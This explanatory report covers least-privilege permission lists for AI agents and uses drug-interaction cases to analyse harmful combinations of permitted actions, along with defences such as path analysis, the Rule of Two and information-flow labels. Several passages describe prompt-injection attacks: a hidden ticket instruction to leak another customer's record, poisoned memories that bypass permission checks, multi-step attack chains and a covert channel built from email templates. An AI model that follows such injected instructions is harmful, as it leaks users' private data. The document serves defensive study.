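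A bigger gap is that the tests are short. Yang and colleagues stopped each scenario after five turns, and most of the other tests end after one task. An attacker who collects a $50 refund on each of a hundred tickets would look harmless in any of these tests. The tests also don't show what happens to a list after months of requests to loosen it. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorising each call and maintaining least privilege over time as separate properties, so a good result on the first doesn't establish the second.

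Researchers measure different things even within a single task. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems, and they want tests to report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Progent's and ToolFence's results on AgentDojo aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and mixes of attacks.

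Shi and colleagues also left out two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, in which the attacker persuades the agent to choose a different but real hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the reviews could fool a person in the same way. That is a fair reason to leave these attacks out of a test of permissions, but the user still ends up in the wrong hotel even though the agent made only calls on the list.

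## Why can permitted actions be harmful together?

Utah's list of renewable drugs includes nitroglycerin, which relieves chest pain from heart disease, and sildenafil (Viagra). Taking both can cause a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. The list also includes lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen, which together can injure the kidneys. Each of these five drugs can be reasonable to renew on its own, but a list of single drugs can't show which combinations are dangerous.

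### A dangerous pair

Nitrates such as nitroglycerin make the muscle in blood vessel walls produce more cGMP, a chemical messenger that relaxes the muscle and widens the vessel. Sildenafil blocks PDE5, an enzyme that normally breaks cGMP down. As *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors bridging the gap between cardiovascular health* explains, a patient who takes both drugs produces extra cGMP and can't clear it, so the vessels widen too much. *Drug-Drug Interactions in the Management of Patients With Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* calls the risk of life-threatening low blood pressure significant.

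The FDA's 2017 *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Viagra rules out sildenafil for anyone who takes nitrates in any form, even occasionally. It adds that nobody knows how long after a dose of sildenafil a patient can safely take a nitrate. Patients often take each drug only as needed, so pharmacy records show when they collected the tablets but not when they took them.

Doctors prescribe nitrates and drugs like sildenafil to the same patients despite the interaction between them. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* summarises a Swedish study of men who had had a heart attack or a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. The study found 5,710 men who had received at least two prescriptions for each type of drug. Taking both was associated with a 39% higher death rate. The interaction probably doesn't explain most of this, because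 few of the events came in the 28 days after a man collected the sildenafil-type drug. Deaths from causes other than heart disease were also 40% higher, which suggests that the men who took both differed in other ways.

In Utah, the agent could encounter this pair if a cardiologist had prescribed the nitroglycerin and another doctor had prescribed the sildenafil. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement requires an interaction check that should catch the combination, but the list itself permits both renewals.

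### A dangerous trio

The kidneys filter blood under pressure. Blood enters each tiny filter through one vessel and leaves through another. Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, makes the body shed water, which leaves less blood to filter. Lisinopril relaxes the outgoing vessel, which lowers the pressure in the filter. The body can compensate with chemicals that hold the incoming vessel open, but ibuprofen stops it from making them. With all three drugs, a combination doctors call the "triple whammy", the pressure may drop too low for the kidneys to work.

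In 2013, Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues studied 487,372 British patients on blood pressure drugs (*Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*). Adding a painkiller like ibuprofen to either a diuretic or a drug like lisinopril did not clearly raise the rate of sudden kidney injury. Adding it to both raised the rate by 31%, so these figures suggest that checking only pairs of drugs would have missed the problem. The increase was 82% in the first 30 days and had disappeared after 90 days.

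Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, found a larger effect in Japan. Among 41,904 patients who added such a painkiller to the other two drugs, there were 20.0 kidney injuries per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 9.6 among patients on the other two drugs alone. That is about one extra injury for every 1,200 patients who take the painkiller for a month. The patients were mostly old, with a median age of 78. Only 262 of them took ibuprofen, so the result describes this type of painkiller more than ibuprofen itself.

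In a newer study, however, much of the same team compared periods on and off the drugs within each of 92,880 patients who had had a kidney injury (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*). The risk on all three drugs was about the same as on just the diuretic and the painkiller together (a ratio of 1.01). If that's right, the danger comes mainly from combining those two drugs, and lisinopril adds little.

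The risk also depended on the type of diuretic. For patients already on the other two drugs, adding a diuretic of hydrochlorothiazide's type multiplied the risk by 1.38, while adding a stronger type, called a loop diuretic, multiplied it by 13.6. Some of the larger increase is probably due to the patients' illness, since doctors often give loop diuretics to people with heart failure. Utah's list includes two loop diuretics, furosemide and torsemide.

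Doctors have known about this combination for more than twenty years and have millions of patient records to study, but they still don't know whether the danger comes from all three drugs together or from only two of them. Someone writing a permission list for a new agent has no such records to show which actions are harmful together.

### How many combinations there are

A list of n entries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a list of 192 entries contains 18,336 pairs and 1,161,280 triples. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need nearly eight working weeks to review the pairs and more than nine years to review the triples. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now gives a total of 190 drugs, which still makes 17,955 pairs and 1,125,180 triples.

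These numbers are how many combinations someone would have to review. Most of the combinations are probably harmless, and some are useful. For example, doctors often want a patient to have both hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril, so one entry on Utah's list is a single tablet that contains both. That tablet and ibuprofen make up the kidney trio, so two entries are enough to produce the harmful combination.

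Many combinations also fall between safe and forbidden. The FDA rules out taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin, but it advises a low starting dose when sildenafil is combined with doxazosin, a drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates. It reports an average further drop in blood pressure of 8 mmHg when sildenafil is taken with amlodipine, another blood pressure drug. Only allowing or forbidding each pair would lose these distinctions.

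Grouping similar drugs saves a lot of work. Not counting combination tablets, Utah's list has nine drugs that act on the same hormone system as lisinopril, five diuretics and nine painkillers of ibuprofen's type. That makes 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 versions of the kidney trio, which a single rule about the three groups would cover. The rule would be crude, though, because Kunitsu and colleagues found a roughly tenfold difference between types of diuretic.

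Call a harmful combination of permitted actions minimal if removing any one member makes it harmless. Checking every pair of actions will miss any minimal combination of three or more. By Lapi and colleagues' figures, the kidney trio of lisinopril, a diuretic and a painkiller is minimal, so checking pairs would miss it. By the 2026 Japanese figures, the diuretic and the painkiller are already harmful without lisinopril, so the trio is not minimal.

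### Kinds of harmful combination

The support agent's four entries make only six pairs and four triples, which a manager could review quickly. But an agent can also repeat actions, take them in different orders and pass work to other agents, so there is much more to review.

In the simplest case, two permitted actions leak data only when combined, such as looking up one customer's record and emailing it to another customer.

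The same two actions can be harmless in a different order. If the agent sends the email before it opens the record, it has nothing to leak. Similarly, looking up a purchase before refunding it lets the agent see whether someone has already refunded it, which it would otherwise discover too late. Order can matter with drugs too. The FDA advises that patients be stable on doxazosin before they start sildenafil. Accounting for order also increases the number of cases, because four entries make four unordered triples but 4³ = 64 three-step sequences.

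Harm can also accumulate from one action repeated many times. A refund of $50 is fine, but 1,000 of them cost the shop $50,000. If the shop can tolerate $1,000 of mistaken refunds a day, the smallest harmful combination has 21 refunds. Reviewing actions in pairs or triples would miss it, but a running total would find it. Similarly, Utah's list includes acetaminophen both on its own and in a headache tablet with butalbital and caffeine. A patient who takes normal doses of both may exceed the safe daily amount and damage their liver.

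Finally, a harmful combination can be split across several agents. Suppose the shop tries to prevent leaks by letting one agent look up records and another send emails. Neither agent's permissions look dangerous on their own, but the first agent can write a summary of a record on the ticket, and the second can copy it into an email to the wrong person.

### Harmful chains in tests

Researchers have built tests around such chains. *STAC* (2025) uses chains of two to six tool calls in which every call before the last must look harmless by itself. At least a third of the chains have four or more calls, so checking pairs of calls could easily miss them. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes chains that carry out a task the agent would refuse if asked directly. These attacks therefore get around the model's own judgement as well as a list that approves one action at a time.

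Long attacks are also harder to stop. In Li and colleagues' tests, AgentLAB's attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time against ToolFence. AgentDojo's much shorter attacks succeeded less often, even with no defence. AgentLAB also contains other kinds of long attack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining.

A chain in *STAC* can end with a call that looks harmful, and checking each call separately might stop it. The support agent's leak would be harder to catch because its last step is an ordinary email to a customer.

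### Why no program can check every system

No program can determine, for every system, whether its rules permit a sequence of steps that leads to harm. In 1976, the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved this even for one narrow kind of harm, in which someone gains a right they didn't have.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell holds rights, such as the right to read or write. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't already have it. The question is whether a given right can leak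 from a given starting table.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that such commands can imitate any computer program, with the table as its memory. They arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the imitated program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so none can tell whether a right will leak.

The proof depends on commands being able to create new rows and columns without limit, and on a single command being able to make several changes at once. If every command makes only one change, a program can always answer the question. A program can also answer it if nobody can create anything new, because the number of possible tables is then finite. That number can still be very large. With five agents, ten files and three rights, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible tables, or about 10⁴⁵.

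This result rules out a single method that works for every system, but people can still analyse particular systems. The support agent, for example, can't edit its own list or create other agents, so it can't gain a fifth entry by itself. The theorem is more relevant to a coding agent that can create files, start other agents and change permission settings.

The theorem is also about how rights spread, but most of the harms above don't require anyone to gain a right. When the support agent emails a record to the wrong customer, it uses two permissions it had from the start. Even if an operator proved that rights could not spread, the agent could still disclose customer data.

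### Old rules against bad combinations

Organisations worried about harmful combinations of permissions long before they had AI agents. One common answer is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, for example, the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. A strict version forbids anyone from holding both roles, while a looser one lets someone hold both but not use both on the same payment.

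The shop could have one agent propose refunds and another issue them. With people, this works because a bad refund would require two employees to conspire or make the same mistake. Two copies of one model are less independent, and a malicious ticket that fools the first may well fool the second. The second agent would be a better check if it saw only the order record and the amount, not the ticket.

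In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described a rule, intended for financial firms, in which past access limits future access. A consultant may open a company's files if they haven't opened a competitor's. For example, a consultant who might advise two competing banks can start with either, but after opening one bank's files can't open the other's.

The support agent's shop could treat all its customers as competitors and count reading a customer's ticket as opening that customer's file. An agent that has read Ben's ticket could then open Ben's record but not Alice's, so it couldn't email Alice's details to Ben. The shop would still need the earlier limit on recipients to stop the agent from sending Ben's record to an outsider. A person would also have to handle the occasional case that involves two accounts, such as a gift.

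This rule is less restrictive for agents than for people. A consultant can't forget a bank's secrets, but the shop can start each ticket with a fresh copy of the agent that has no memory of earlier tickets. This works only if the agent has no other way to carry information between tickets, such as a shared file of notes.

Brewer and Nash saw a similar problem with consultants. Suppose one consultant advises Bank A and an oil company, and another advises Bank B and the same oil company. Both obey the reading rule, but the first could copy Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, where the second would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that restricts what a consultant can write after reading other companies' files.

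Neither separation of duty nor Brewer and Nash's rule limits the total effect of repeated actions. An agent could obey both and still issue a thousand bad refunds, each to the right customer.

### Permissions spread over several agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends this concern about indirect paths to organisations with many agents. Least privilege limits what each agent can access. Parisel argues that operators should also consider what an agent could bring about through other agents it can influence, and proposes "least autonomy" to limit this.

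The analysis begins with a map of influence. One agent may be able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can message each other. The map keeps only the links that span enough of the organisation to matter. To measure this, Parisel places every resource on a tree, like an organisation chart, and defines the distance between two different resources as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

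Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. If F = 1.75, two resources in different parts of the finance department (depth 2) are about 0.055 apart. A resource in finance and one in engineering are about 0.219 apart if the smallest unit containing both is at depth 1.

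An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach along the map's links, directly or through other agents. In the shop, the agent that looks up records can write a summary that the email agent reads. If the map keeps that link, the first agent's effective autonomy includes both looking up records and sending email, even though sending email isn't on its own list.

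A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective permissions span more than a set distance, someone has approved every link, and no group of agents matches certain patterns that Parisel calls collusion. A group can match a pattern without its agents intending anything. In one constructed example, an agent requests access to a release and writes evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to grant the request. Both agents stay well within the distance limit, at 0.219 against a limit of 0.5, but the first can influence the decision on its own request. The shop's two refund agents would have the same weakness if the one proposing a refund also wrote the explanation that the other relied on.

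This is a useful way to look for harmful combinations of permissions, but nobody knows yet how well it works in practice. Parisel illustrates it with ten invented agents and reports no measurements. The analysis also deliberately assumes the worst case, treating any agent that can influence another as if it had all the other's permissions, and every message channel as if it carried influence both ways. In a company where most agents can message each other, it could flag many harmless arrangements.

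The model would also miss some harmful combinations. It ignores time and the order of actions, and it covers secrecy and tampering but not financial loss, so it wouldn't flag a thousand small refunds. It treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart because both involve the same resource. The operator has to supply an accurate tree, sensitivity labels and a record of which approvals unlock what. They also have to repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

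## Can dangerous combinations be found before they do harm?

Some dangerous combinations of actions can be found before they do harm. Medicine relies mostly on tables of drug pairs known to interact, and some pairs were added only after they had harmed patients. People who build agents have an advantage because they can know what each tool reads and where it sends data. This lets them predict many data leaks, but they are much worse at predicting other kinds of harm.

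### How an interaction checker works

An interaction checker is software that compares a patient's drugs with a table of known interactions. Editors compile the table from case reports, trials and laboratory studies. An entry names two drugs and usually gives the mechanism, a severity grade and advice, such as monitoring the patient or avoiding the combination. The grades differ between products. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland, which have four, five and six grades.

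Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril and sertraline wants to add ibuprofen. The checker looks up ibuprofen with lisinopril, then ibuprofen with sertraline, and shows a warning for each entry it finds in its table. A patient on ten drugs who starts another needs only ten lookups. Writing the table is the hard part, but the editors do that once for everyone.

Doctors need help spotting dangerous drug combinations. In *Drug-Drug Interactions*, the psychiatrist Neil Sandson cites a survey in which 263 physicians recognised only 54% of the potentially fatal combinations, which included sildenafil with a nitrate. He also cites an Israeli study of 775,186 patients, in which exposure to severe potential interactions fell by 62.8% after clinics and pharmacies introduced computerised alerts.

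### What the checkers miss

Drug-interaction tables disagree widely. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, looked up six common antidepressants in five popular products. At least one product listed each of 1,206 drugs as interacting with sertraline, but all five agreed on only 12% of them. At least one product rated the interaction severe for 565 drugs, while all five did so for only six.

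Much of the disagreement over severity comes from how each product uses its grades. Micromedex rated 97% of its sertraline interactions severe, while Lexi-Interact rated 9% of its own severe. But products can also differ sharply on a single pair of drugs. Three rated the interaction between the antibiotic clarithromycin and the antidepressant fluvoxamine severe, one rated it moderate and one rated it minor.

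Agreement between databases looks much better if the count includes drug pairs that neither database lists. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compared two free databases on 19,652 pairs and found the same grade for 77%. However, about 13,750 of those matches were pairs for which neither database listed an interaction. Among the roughly 5,900 pairs for which at least one did, the grades matched for only 24%.

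Databases agree even less on interactions involving herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, found 120 potential interactions using four databases. Only two appeared in all four, and 104 appeared in just one.

None of this shows which product is right. A longer table may contain real dangers that the others lack, or just more interactions backed by weak evidence and more warnings that clinicians learn to dismiss. In an older test that Sandson describes, which had a clearer standard, nine programs checked the drug lists of six invented patients. The lists contained 16 well-established interactions, of which the best program caught 88% and the worst 44%.

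Most drug-interaction checkers also compare only two drugs at a time, and *Understanding and preventing drug–drug and drug–gene interactions* points out that such software can't assess a larger combination. *Opioid metabolism and drug-drug interaction in cancer* adds that, for a patient on many drugs, it often produces disjointed warnings that don't show which danger is most likely or what to do about it. Editors can add well-known trios by hand, and some tools do recognise that lisinopril, a diuretic and a painkiller can together harm the kidneys, but there are few other trios to add. *Mining and visualizing high-order directional drug interaction effects using the FAERS database* explains that experimental data on three or more drugs are scarce, so researchers often predict their joint effect from results for pairs. That method will tend to miss any harm that appears only when all the drugs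 are taken together.

A perfect table would still depend on a complete list of what the patient takes. *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management* compared a urology department's admission records with careful drug histories. In the group whose nurses had no special training, the records omitted 449 of the 1,277 drugs patients were taking (35%). Nearly half of the missing drugs were available without a prescription. Training some of the nurses lowered the overall figure only to 33%. Doctronic's agent has a similar problem, since pharmacy records don't include ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, and the agent can account for it only if the patient mentions it.

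### Interactions that nobody has recorded yet

The most basic gap is that a table can't include an interaction nobody has noticed. The FDA approved the allergy drug terfenadine, sold as Seldane, in 1985. The body normally converts nearly all of it into fexofenadine, the substance that relieves allergy symptoms. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block the enzyme responsible, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and can cause a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. One of these antibiotics is clarithromycin, an alternative in Alabama's strep protocol.

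Reports of heart problems with terfenadine began only after its approval. The manufacturer sent warning letters to health professionals in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and the label gained a prominent warning in 1992. These steps greatly reduced dangerous prescribing but didn't end it. In a study that Sandson describes, researchers took prescriptions for terfenadine and the antibiotic erythromycin to 50 pharmacies around Washington, D.C. Sixteen pharmacies filled both, even though 48 of the 50 used software designed to catch such pairs. When the researchers asked the 16 pharmacists whether the drugs were safe together, nine said yes.

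The FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) argues that even perfect prescribing wouldn't have removed the risk. Patients often kept leftover tablets and took them the next spring, perhaps while on an antibiotic from another doctor. The list of drugs known to interact with terfenadine was also still growing.

The FDA accepted this risk for years because some patients might do better on terfenadine than on its rivals. It changed its mind once fexofenadine became available as a separate drug, with essentially all the benefit and no sign of the heart risk. The FDA's final notice (1998) withdrew terfenadine's approval from November of that year. After years of trying to keep people from taking terfenadine in dangerous combinations, the lasting solution was to replace it. The support agent's shop can similarly replace free-text email with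 approved templates.

Harm can also appear much faster. In Japan in 1993, 18 patients taking sorivudine, an antiviral drug for shingles, died within 40 days of its approval. All of them were also taking a cancer drug that the body turns into fluorouracil. Sorivudine stops the body from breaking down fluorouracil, so fluorouracil rose to lethal levels.

Deaths like these attract attention, but a modest rise in blood sugar usually doesn't, since each doctor sees only a few cases and has other explanations for them. In 2011, Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues looked for such effects in the FDA's database of adverse-event reports. They identified the side effects commonly reported for drugs that disturb blood sugar, then searched for pairs of drugs where reports listing both drugs showed the same pattern. The antidepressant paroxetine and the statin pravastatin stood out. In the records of 239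 patients at three medical centres, blood sugar rose by an average of 19 mg/dl after patients began taking both drugs, an effect neither drug had alone. Among those with diabetes, the average rise was 48 mg/dl.

This was an impressive way to find an interaction before anyone suspected it, but later studies didn't support the result. A review of 2,149 patients in Palo Alto found no significant difference in blood sugar between people on this pair and people on other combinations of a statin and a similar antidepressant. Only 65 of them took paroxetine with pravastatin, so the review could have missed a modest effect. GSK's *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine* describes a larger study of new diabetes cases. In one of its two insurance databases, the risk on both drugs was 1.02 times the risk on paroxetine alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97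 to 1.07. GSK sells paroxetine, follow-up was short, and blood sugar can rise without a diagnosis of diabetes, but the original finding now looks doubtful.

Operators could search their logs in the same way for pairs of tool calls that tend to come before complaints. They would find some leads worth checking, but many would be false, and they would find them only after the harm had begun.

### Tracing a path through the permission list

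Dangerous combinations of an agent's tools can often be worked out from the tools themselves, because a programmer decided what the lookup function reads and where the email function sends its text, whereas nobody designed clarithromycin to block an enzyme. Static analysis uses such facts to examine a system without running it. Invariant Labs, a security company, has built a tool along these lines and calls the dangerous paths "toxic flows".

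For the support agent, an analyst would first mark what each entry brings in and sends out. Reading a ticket brings in text that a stranger wrote. Looking up a record brings in private data. Sending an email carries text outside the shop, and issuing a refund moves money. Next, the analyst would draw an arrow wherever the output of one tool can reach the input of another. Everything the agent reads goes into the model's context, and the model writes the email, so there are arrows from the ticket and the record to the email. Finally, a program would search for any path from private data to an outside recipient, and it would find one from the customer record to the email.

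The search is fast because it visits each tool and each arrow at most once, instead of trying every possible sequence of actions. A list with 50 tools and 2,000 arrows takes a few thousand steps. Long paths are no harder to find than short ones, including paths that a table of dangerous pairs could easily miss. For example, if one agent summarizes a record on a ticket and a second agent copies the summary into an email, the search finds the path from the record to the ticket to the email, as long as the map includes both agents.

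However, the analysis shows only what could happen. Because the model can mix anything in its context into anything it writes, every tool that reads private data has a path to every tool that sends text out. Most useful agents have at least one of each, so an operator who rejected every whitelist with such a path would rule out most useful agents.

The map still helps in deciding where to cut a path. If the shop allows lookups only for the customer on the ticket, no other customer's data enters the context and the path between customers disappears. Fixed email templates narrow the path but don't close it, because the choice of template can carry information. With 20 templates, two emails in order can convey 20² = 400 different messages, enough to encode any of the 366 possible birthdays. An attacker who controlled the model could therefore learn another customer's birthday from two ordinary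 emails. This attack is unlikely, but it shows why limiting the lookup is the better fix.

Path analysis depends on an accurate description of every tool. If the analyst marks a download tool as bringing data in and doesn't realise that it can also upload files, the map won't show that data can leave through it. Path analysis also finds only the kinds of path someone has chosen to look for. A search for leaks won't find a thousand refunds of $50, because they involve no private data.

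### Rules against holding certain powers together

A simpler approach is to count capabilities instead of making the map. In June 2025, Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in the content that makes the agent read the private data and send it to the attacker. This attack fails if any of the three is missing.

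Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" that October. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions such as issuing refunds as well as sending messages.

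The support agent has all three. The shop could take away the agent's access to records, but then the agent couldn't check an order. It could have the agent draft emails and refunds for a person to send, but that would lose most of the saved labour. It could also stop the agent from reading tickets and have customers choose from a form, which would work for broken lamps but not for unusual complaints. Each option makes the agent less useful, but a manager can apply the rule in five minutes without any special software, and it catches the combination behind many real attacks.

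It also allows a lot of harm. If the shop gives the agent tickets and refunds but no customer records, the agent has only two of the three properties. An attacker can still use a malicious ticket to trick it into issuing a refund, and can do this repeatedly. If staff instead give the agent its tasks, so that it reads nothing an outsider wrote, it can still send Alice's record to Ben by mistake.

A rule that counts only within a session can also miss an attack that spans several. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a manipulated product page and saved the page's hidden instructions to its memory. The agent later recalled them while working on other websites, where they bypassed its permission checks. Each session might have looked acceptable by itself, so the rule has to treat a saved memory as untrusted input unless its source is known.

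### Putting labels on the data

Path analysis and the Rule of Two treat a tool the same way every time the agent uses it, even though the support agent should be able to email Ben about his own order but not about Alice's. Information-flow control can tell these emails apart because software labels each piece of data and checks the labels at every call. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976 among the foundations of this approach.

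Each piece of data x has a label R(x), the set of people who may see it. When the agent combines x and y, the result's label is R(x) ∩ R(y), because only people who may see both may see the result. The agent may send data to a person only if that person is in the data's label.

Now suppose Ben's ticket contains a hidden instruction to look up Alice's record and email it to him. The ticket carries the label {Ben, staff}. The agent obeys and reads Alice's record, which carries {Alice, staff}. Since the model could use anything it has read, the software gives its next email the combined label:

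{Ben, staff} ∩ {Alice, staff} = {staff}

Ben isn't in that set, so the enforcement point blocks the email. The email is blocked even if the model paraphrases the record, translates it or hides it in a poem, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. If the agent had read Ben's own record instead, the label would have stayed {Ben, staff} and the email would have gone out. Order also matters, because the check allows any email to Ben that the agent sends before opening Alice's record.

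This simple version blocks too much. Once the agent has opened Alice's record, it can't send Ben anything for the rest of the session, even the shop's opening hours. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, reduces this problem. As Shah and Kathrotia explain, it puts both confidentiality and trust labels on messages, tool arguments and outputs, and it can hide a sensitive output behind a variable. The model sees a placeholder such as "record 1", so Alice's details stay out of its context. It can still pass the placeholder to another tool, where the software checks the label of the real contents. On AgentDojo, hiding outputs this way let FIDES complete a wider range of tasks securely.

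Trust labels are harder to use at the support desk, where every refund starts with a ticket and every ticket is untrusted. A policy that untrusted text must not influence a payment would block all refunds. The shop could take the amount and the account from its own order records, so that an attacker couldn't alter either one through a ticket. The decision to refund would still depend on the customer's word, so the shop has to make an exception for that decision.

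### A plan written as code

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the plan from the data. One model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as an order number from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues see the code as a valuable new layer because good methods already exist for analysing how data moves through a program.

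At the shop, the trusted request would be the manager's standing instructions. The program might read the ticket, look up the order, issue a refund if the second model reports damage, and email the customer. Ben's hidden instruction arrives after the program is written, so it can't add a step that looks up Alice, but it could still corrupt a value. If the program takes the customer number from the text of the ticket, Ben can write Alice's number there, and the program will fetch her record. The labels then stop the program from sending her details to Ben's address.

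In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the independent test described earlier, it completed about a third fewer tasks than an undefended agent. The two tests used different models, and CaMeL depends heavily on the model's ability to write a correct program before seeing the data. RTBAS, another system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, uses a model to judge which earlier material each call depends on. It prevented all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo with only a small loss of utility, but its protection depends on that model's judgement.

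Writing the plan first doesn't suit every task. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the plan depends on the email, so a system that keeps untrusted text out of the plan can't help much. Christodorescu and colleagues also note that these designs assume tools with a clear meaning. A label check works well on a function that emails one customer, but it has much less information to use when a coding agent runs a Python program that could send any file anywhere.

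### Keeping the labels attached

Label checks work only while the labels stay with the data, and agents constantly rewrite what they have read. Shah and Kathrotia tested systems that merge an agent's old memories to save space. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. For example, if a customer says the shop refunds all broken lamps, the merged memory might record this as the shop's policy. Storing each memory with a label of its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

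Merging can also cause trusted material to be labelled untrusted. If a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything in it, one untrusted ticket makes a whole day's notes untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

The software must also attach the labels itself. In one cited study, one planted line of text made a naive check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, because the check relied on the origin stated in the text.

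Some leaks don't pass through any labelled text. For example, the scheduling assistant can reveal a confidential interview by its choice of free slots. CaMeL's strict mode deals with this by labelling everything inside a branch of the program with the data that decided the branch. Pandey and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this approach, because strict mode accepts false alarms, blocking some messages that would have been identical whatever the secret was.

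The table applies the three methods to harmful combinations from the shop and the scheduling assistant. The refunds in the last row still need a daily cap.

| Combination | Path analysis | Rule of Two | Label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's record emailed to Ben | Finds the path | Flags the agent if it also reads tickets | Block the email |
| The same leak, split between two agents | Finds it if the map covers both agents | Misses it if someone assesses each agent alone | Block it if labels stay with the shared notes |
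| Free slots that reveal a secret | Finds a path from the calendar to the message | Flags the agent if it also reads outside messages | Block it only if they cover choices as well as text |
| A thousand refunds of $50 | Misses it when searching for leaks | Misses it if the agent has no private data | Miss it once the shop exempts refunds |

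## What happens when the agent needs something that is not on the list?

A doctor who needs a drug that isn't on the hospital formulary can ask for an exception. Similarly, the support agent can pass an $80 refund, which is over its limit, to a supervisor. If E is the set of actions that the exception process allows, the real boundary is W ∪ E, but the proof about the permission list covers only W. In both medicine and software, E tends to be large, and reviewers approve most of the requests they see.

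### Requests for unlisted drugs

When a doctor orders an unlisted drug, the hospital pharmacist first looks for a listed substitute. If there isn't one, the pharmacy may still supply the original drug as long as it suits the patient, according to *Formulary Reconciliation*.

Some health plans send such requests to a committee. Topol, Weiss and colleagues studied one at Maccabi, Israel's second-largest health plan, in *Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* (2024). Its twelve members, who include doctors, pharmacists, a legal adviser and a budget adviser, vote on whether to pay for drugs outside the national list. They approved 282 of 335 requests (84.2%). The study left out drugs for cancer and blood diseases, which made up 60% of all requests, so the overall approval rate may differ.

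Cost explains most of the refusals. The committee approved 251 of the 259 requests within management's cost limit (97%), but only 31 of the 76 above it (41%). Good evidence that the drug works also made approval much more likely.

The committee's refusals weren't clearly better judged than its approvals. Of the 53 patients it turned down, 28 either got worse without the drug or got it through private insurance and clearly benefited. Of the 282 it approved, 67 got no benefit, stopped because of predictable side effects, or didn't take the drug properly. A strict exception process can therefore do harm too.

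Exceptions can also add up. Hamad Medical Corporation, Qatar's main hospital provider, has a broad formulary that covers every class of drug. Even so, *Investigating physicians' views on non-formulary prescribing* reports that the corporation's spending on unlisted drugs rose from 61.5 million riyals in 2013 to 70.6 million in the first eight months of 2016, a 72% increase in average monthly spending.

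### Overridden alerts

Drug interaction alerts are a weaker barrier because the doctor who wants the exception also grants it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites earlier studies in which doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.7% of these alerts. In one study of high-priority alerts, doctors overrode 87.3% of the most severe ones.

An override isn't always a mistake. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or about 92%. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. For another 27.1%, doctors said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept both drugs but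 said they would follow the alert's advice. However, the doctors picked these reasons from a menu, which doesn't prove that they followed through.

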